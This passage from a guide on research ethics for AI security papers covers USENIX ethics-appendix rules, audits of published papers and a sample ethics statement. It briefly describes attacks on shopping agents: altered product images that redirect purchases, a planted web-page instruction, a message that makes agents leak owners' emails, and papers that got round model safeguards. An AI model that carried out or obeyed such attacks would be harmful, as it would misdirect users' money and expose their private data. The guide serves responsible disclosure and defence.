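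The code that alters the images is riskier, because it could work on any product. But it relies on standard techniques and a public model, so publishing it mainly makes an attack more convenient. Other researchers need the code to check the comparison between the two agents. Publishing it was reasonable, though the author could first have warned people who run agents on these models.

The altered images help researchers check the results, and they have little value to anyone who doesn't sell the same products. They should be public too, but each file name should clearly label the image as altered, because the images look almost normal and someone might otherwise use them as stock photographs in a real shop.

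A stronger attack in a similar shop could justify a different decision about releasing the code. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) altered one of five product pictures on a page, and the agents chose that product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20% when the picture was unaltered. The attack also worked on versions of the models that other people had trained further. A dishonest seller could profit from it, so the program that creates the images would be much more valuable to them than the code for a weaker attack. Researchers could release the shop and a few sample images immediately, and give the program to companies that build on the affected models 90 days before releasing it to everyone else.

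## Writing and judging the ethics analysis

Researchers have to explain to readers their decisions about where to run tests, whom to warn and what to release. Many papers do this in one line, such as "We used only public models and no human subjects". That line explains why no ethics board reviewed the work, but it gives almost no information about the people the work could affect. The most detailed instructions for writing a fuller analysis come from the USENIX Security conference, which no longer requires authors to follow them.

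### The parts of the analysis

For its 2026 conference, USENIX required an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". Authors had to analyse the effects on stakeholders or justify a different approach. The analysis has five parts:

1. **Stakeholders.** Authors list everyone the work could affect, including companies, society at large and the research team.
2. **Impacts.** For each stakeholder, authors describe what the experiment may have done to them and what publication could do to them, now and later. They also name the ethical principles they used, and the four in *The Menlo Report* are a starting point.
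3. **Harms.** These include tangible harms, such as losing money, and violations of rights that may leave no visible damage, such as studying data that people expected to stay private.
4. **Mitigations.** Authors describe what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain.
5. **Decisions.** Authors explain why they went ahead with the research and, separately, why they are publishing it.

Running a study can be easier to justify than publishing it, or harder. Running the simulated shop was easy to justify because it endangered nobody, but the published code might help a dishonest seller. Holzbauer and colleagues had the opposite problem when they tested access keys they had found in public skills. Publishing the number of working keys hurts nobody, but that doesn't justify having used them.

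Authors often have to guess how likely an outcome is, and USENIX encourages them to state and defend these assumptions. In an attack paper, the most important assumption is usually how many attackers already know the method. If the paper states this assumption, reviewers who disagree can challenge it.

USENIX also warns authors against deciding first and then looking for an argument to support the decision. It suggests asking how someone outside the project would judge the research. An impartial judgment is much easier before the experiment, when dropping a bad idea means losing a week of work rather than a year.

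The analysis also covers the research team's well-being, and USENIX wants to see that the most junior members could make the decisions that were right for themselves.

### When consequences and rights disagree

For help with the decisions, USENIX recommends *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), by Tadayoshi Kohno, Yasemin Acar and Wulf Loh. In the original trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Kohno, Acar and Loh wrote similar dilemmas about security research and analysed them in two ways. A consequentialist analysis compares the total harms and benefits of each choice. A deontological analysis starts from duties and rights, such as the right to privacy. They don't argue that either approach is the correct one.

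Judging an experiment by its consequences and judging it by people's rights can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a researcher wants to plant a harmless instruction on a public web page and count how many agents follow it. The test would make 1,000 strangers' agents add an odd word to a reply, and the results would help developers protect 100,000 people. The experiment looks worthwhile if judged by its consequences. But none of the 1,000 owners agreed to it, and someone who treats consent as a right won't accept that a benefit to other people makes up for this.

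Respect for people's rights can also favour publishing. Suppose the researcher discovers a message that makes agents built on an abandoned open model send their owners' emails to a stranger, and nobody is left to fix the model. The researcher estimates that 50 owners will have emails leaked if the flaw stays secret and 500 if a paper describes it, because many owners will be slow to switch. Secrecy would mean fewer victims, but thousands of people trust these agents with private emails, and secrecy would deny them the chance to decide whether to keep using the agents.

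In both cases, the disagreement is a good reason to look for another option. The researcher could invite owners to take part in the web-page test, and could warn users of the abandoned model without publishing the message.

If both analyses support the same decision, USENIX suggests writing up both, since agreement gives readers more confidence. If they don't, authors should explain which analysis they followed and why. Authors probably leave out the analysis of rights more often than the other. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, who often described ethics as a balance between harm and benefit.

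### How the USENIX rules changed

Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from four leading security conferences. The earliest mention of research ethics was one sentence in the USENIX call for 2013. In 2022 USENIX and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) set up research ethics committees, partly because of the dispute over the flawed Linux patches.

These committees advise the conference chairs, who make the final decision. A committee normally sees only the papers that a reviewer has flagged, so a reviewer who cares only about the technical results can let a dangerous paper through.

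In 2025 USENIX became the first of the four conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. Hantke and colleagues report that the rule surprised many authors and that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because of missing sections. This figure presumably covers only early rejections, since leading conferences eventually reject most submissions.

In 2025, USENIX required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but didn't require them to follow the guidelines precisely. The 2026 rules were stricter, and the chairs could reject a paper without review for an inadequate ethics statement or for giving the appendix the wrong name.

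For 2027, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional but "strongly encouraged", for reasons given in its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026, revised 7 July). USENIX still believes that papers in its field "frequently, if not always" raise ethical questions, and that researchers should deal with them before starting their research. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every submission, and the conference can reject a paper on those grounds.

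With this change, USENIX wants authors and reviewers to focus their effort on papers with a new or substantial risk of harm. It expects the common case, "involving established research approaches", to need only limited analysis. It still refers authors to the 2026 guidelines for examples.

This makes sense for a paper that speeds up a well-known encryption method, but it is riskier for a paper on attacks against AI. Researchers have fooled image classifiers with altered pictures for more than a decade, so the approach is established, but it becomes more dangerous when the model that misreads the picture can spend someone's money.

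The 2027 rule also relies on authors to notice that their paper isn't a common case. One of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said the papers with the most ethical problems are the ones whose authors don't realise that ethics applies. USENIX may ask authors for missing information, but a reviewer first has to notice it's missing.

The open-science appendix is still compulsory, so authors who withhold attack code must explain why in writing. Oddly, they don't have to explain why it is safe to publish such code. However, USENIX now lets authors give reviewers confidential copies of material they won't make public, which removes one reason to release dangerous code.

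Nobody can know yet what effect the change will have. Authors submitted the first papers under the new rule in late August 2026, and USENIX scheduled its first early rejections for 6 October.

### What other conferences ask for

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six security conferences. The table also includes the USENIX rules for 2025 and 2027.

| Conference | Is an ethics section required? | Other details |
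|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2025 | Yes | Authors could depart from the guidelines |
| USENIX Security 2026 | Yes, as a separate appendix | Stakeholder analysis unless authors justify another approach |
| USENIX Security 2027 | No, but strongly encouraged | Reviewers may ask for more information |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | Yes | Board review and disclosure where relevant |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Only if the paper raises ethical concerns | Uses the USENIX guidelines for 2026 |
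| NDSS 2026 | Depends on the paper | Authors must anticipate harm from both research and publication |
| EuroS&P and AsiaCCS 2026 | No | One or two sentences of guidance |

All six can reject a paper on ethical grounds, so an author who sends the same study to two of them may face rejection under quite different instructions. One person told Hantke and colleagues about a paper that one leading conference rejected for ethical reasons and another accepted.

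A rule that requires an ethics section only for some papers also leaves authors to judge whether theirs needs one. ACM CCS gives human subjects, user data and "real-world vulnerability analysis" as examples of work that does. The shop was simulated, but LLaVA and Qwen are real models with real users, so an author could in good faith read the rule either way. CCS is clearer about ethics board approval, which it considers neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient.

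NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist, answering each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. A team that attacked a downloaded model can correctly answer "not applicable" to the questions about human subjects. The team must still answer separate questions about harmful effects on society and safeguards for risky releases, which the one-line statement about human subjects doesn't cover.

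### What published papers report

Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed all 1,154 papers that four leading security conferences published in 2024, before any of the conferences required an ethics section. Of these papers, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics, 270 had a dedicated ethics section, and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere in the text.

Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the remaining 1,038 (21%). Some papers without human subjects had little to discuss, since many contained mathematical proofs or proposed better system designs. Even so, many researchers seem to treat ethics as a matter for studies with participants.

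The papers that did discuss ethics usually covered familiar topics. Of these, 257 mentioned reporting a flaw to the people responsible, and 159 weighed risks or tried to reduce them. Only 18 discussed fairness, such as whether the work burdened vulnerable groups.

These numbers depend partly on how researchers count. Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the same conferences and year for words related to ethics and found them in 22.3%, while Sri Ramulu and colleagues read papers by hand and got 27%. A keyword search can miss a paper that discusses harm without using the expected words.

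Happe and Cito studied a smaller group of 54 papers, published from 2023 to 2026, in which misuse is easy to foresee. Each paper presents an AI agent that breaks into computer systems to test their security. They found 35 in a research database and the other 19 by following citations to two early papers. Happe scored the papers on eleven points and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then repeated the scoring, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

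| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the experiment and its immediate targets | 49 | 91% |
| Recognition that others could misuse the agent | 31 | 57% |
| Release of the code or the attack prompts | 27 | 50% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harm and benefit, with a decision | 4 | 7% |

Most teams therefore described how they kept the agent from damaging their own lab, but few described any protection for people outside it. Papers that mentioned misuse were also no more likely to withhold code or prompts. Among the papers that released either, 70% mentioned misuse, compared with 44% of the others.

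The 15% includes only papers that reported disclosing a flaw, restricting access for safety reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. But 43% of the papers didn't state whether their code was available, and some of those teams may have kept it private as a precaution. If all of them did, and general security advice also counts, the share rises to 70%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but the papers don't include enough information to determine it.

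Nine papers described getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's provider. The one team that found a new software vulnerability did report it to the vendor. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers have come to see these bypasses as an ordinary step in the work rather than as flaws to report.

The audits show what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. A team may have warned a provider and not mentioned it, or described precautions it didn't take. Reviewers have the same difficulty. One told Sri Ramulu and colleagues, "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up."

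### Whether to require a statement

The best argument for requiring an ethics section is that it reaches authors who wouldn't otherwise have thought about ethics. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, ten senior and ten junior, and more than half said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their own work. One said the 2025 USENIX rule had made them think more about ethics than they had for any other conference.

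The main fear is that authors will treat the section as a formality. Two junior researchers admitted they copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords. Two others doubted the effort was worthwhile when so few past submissions had raised serious concerns.

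Neither side can rely much on these interviews. Twenty people can't represent a whole field, and those who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. None of the three studies measured whether a required statement prevents harm.

Copying is a weaker objection than it sounds, because someone who pastes in another paper's statement would probably have written nothing without the rule. The bigger problem may be that a reviewer who has read thirty identical paragraphs skims the next one, which could describe a real danger.

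Happe and Cito expect the gap between recognising misuse and preventing it to persist under the 2026 rules, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing a harm without doing anything about it. They want conferences to ask authors what concrete steps prevent the harm and what harm they have accepted. The low scores don't show that the rules failed, since most of the papers Happe and Cito studied came out before the rules did.

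Hantke and colleagues would keep the section compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions. Every author would go through the main USENIX questions, and those with nothing to report could then certify that they are exempt. This seems better than either recent USENIX rule. A cryptographer could finish in five minutes. An author who publishes attack code would have to state that nobody could be harmed in order to claim the exemption, and that is harder to do carelessly than leaving out an optional appendix.

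Conferences could also check whether the statements are true. Each year they might pick fifty papers at random and, after publication, ask the companies named in them whether and when they received a report. This would take little work and would provide some evidence of researchers' conduct as well as their writing.

### Rewriting a one-line statement

Paredes La Torre's paper on the simulated shop has no ethics statement. The usual one would have been, "We used only public models and no human subjects." A fuller statement could follow the five parts of the USENIX analysis. In the version below, everything in italics is invented, and the rest comes from the study or follows from it.

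It could begin with the facts behind the original sentence:

> We tested two open-weight models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on our own servers, in an online shop that we built for the experiment. The shop had no customers, and we collected no information about living people. *The product photographs came from a library whose licence lets us alter and republish them, and none shows a person.*

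This keeps everything that was accurate in the one-line version. Naming the models lets readers check whether they use them, whereas "public models" could mean any of thousands. The sentence about photographs covers people who may appear in the test data.

The stakeholders come next:

> The experiment affected only our team. Publication could affect people who run shopping agents on these models, companies that sell such agents, honest sellers who might lose orders, and the models' developers. Dishonest sellers could also use our results.

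The original sentence mentions none of these people, since none of them took part. The authors can then describe the impacts and harms:

> Our results can help people choose a model, because the strongest attack added about 57 percentage points to LLaVA's failure rate and about 14 to Qwen's. They could also help someone disrupt purchases in a shop that accepts pictures from outside sellers, and a customer might pay for the wrong item. People who never hear of this paper would face a higher risk without any say in it. We did not measure how often an attacker could make an agent buy a particular product.

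These sentences are specific enough for a reviewer to check against the results. A shop owner can learn from the last one what the study leaves unknown, and it stops readers from assuming the attack is an easy way to make money. The sentence about people who never hear of the paper concerns their rights, and it would matter even if nobody lost money.

The mitigations are the hardest part to write honestly:

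> *On 5 January 2026 we sent our results and sample images to the developers of both models. One team replied and put a warning on its download page. We also tested a check that compares the name of the chosen product with the order before the agent pays. It stopped 61 of 100 wrong purchases, and we have released it with the attack code.* Some people will use the models without any such check, and we cannot recall the code once others have copied it.

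Almost all the facts in this passage are invented, because rewording alone couldn't supply them. Someone has to send the reports and test the defence. An author who realises the night before the deadline that nobody has been told yet can admit this, and then send the emails.

The invented check fails in 39 of 100 cases. Authors should report the failures of a partial defence like this one, so that people who install it know they still need to watch their agent.

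The statement ends with the two decisions:

> We went ahead because a simulated shop could answer our question without putting any customer at risk. *We had agreed to stop if an agent contacted an outside address, and none did.*
>
> We are publishing because the attack techniques are standard and many attackers could already use them, while people who choose a model had no comparison of these two. We assume that some of those people will learn of our results. If few do, publication may help attackers more than it helps users. We also think that people have a right to know that a picture can mislead an agent that spends their money. *We will review the release of the code in January 2027, when such agents may be more common.*

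A reviewer might doubt that many attackers could already use the techniques, or that buyers read research papers. The reviewer can raise these objections because the statement includes what the decision depends on. The final sentence follows Happe and Cito's recommendation that authors consider how better models could change the risks. Only two of the 54 papers they examined mentioned that future models could make misuse worse.

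The whole statement fits on the one page that USENIX allows, and many papers need much less. A team that measures how fast a published defence runs could write: "We measured the running time of an existing defence on a downloaded model, using invented text. We developed no attack and released only the timing code. We could not identify anyone the results would put at risk." This takes about as much effort as the one-line statement, but it shows that the team considered publication as well as the experiment.

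### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can use these questions even if the conference doesn't require an ethics section:

1. Who could suffer from this paper without having taken part in the experiment?
2. Do the authors justify publication separately from the experiment?
3. Which safeguards protect the public, and which protect only the laboratory?
4. Whom did the authors tell about the flaw, when did they tell them, and what happened next?
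5. Which harms remain, and who will bear them?
6. Does the work violate anyone's rights, even if it does more good than harm overall?
7. Which assumption matters most to the decision to publish, and what is the evidence for it?
8. Does the released material match the description in the statement?

The reviewer has to open the files to answer the last question. If a paper claims to withhold its successful attack prompts, the reviewer should check that the logs don't contain them.

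When an ethics analysis leaves a question unanswered, reviewers have reason to ask the authors about it before rejecting the paper. The people Hantke and colleagues interviewed generally saw rejection as a last resort. They pointed out that authors can often still report a flaw during the review period, but can't undo the mistreatment of participants.

Reviewers should also be careful not to penalize authors for disclosing remaining harms. An ethics statement that lists three can look worse than one that lists none, even though the team behind the second may not have looked for any. If reviewers reject papers for being candid, authors will write vaguer statements.

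### Signs of an empty statement

Some common sentences sound reassuring but leave out what a reader needs.

| Sentence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "We used only public models." | Who relies on those models, and what the paper would let an attacker do |
| "Our ethics board approved the study." | Risks to people outside the study, which the board may not have considered |
| "We followed ethical guidelines." | Which guidelines, and what the team did differently because of them |
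| "All experiments ran in an isolated environment." | What could happen when someone else runs the code |
| "This work will help defenders." | What a defender can do after reading it |
| "We will notify the affected companies." | When, and why the team hasn't done so already |

Any of these sentences can be true and useful in a longer statement, but they are a bad sign when nothing specific follows. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found a few papers that claimed to follow ethical guidelines without naming any.

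Another bad sign is an ethics statement that would fit a different paper equally well. If it could appear unchanged in both a study of altered images and a study of malicious skills, the team probably didn't analyse the ethics of its own work. A long list of stakeholders is also a bad sign if it had no effect on what the team did.

The length and polish of an ethics analysis are poor guides to its quality, since a language model can produce a full page about stakeholders in seconds. Reviewers can learn more from details that only the team could have supplied, such as the date of a report, the developer's reply, or an experiment the team dropped because it was too risky.
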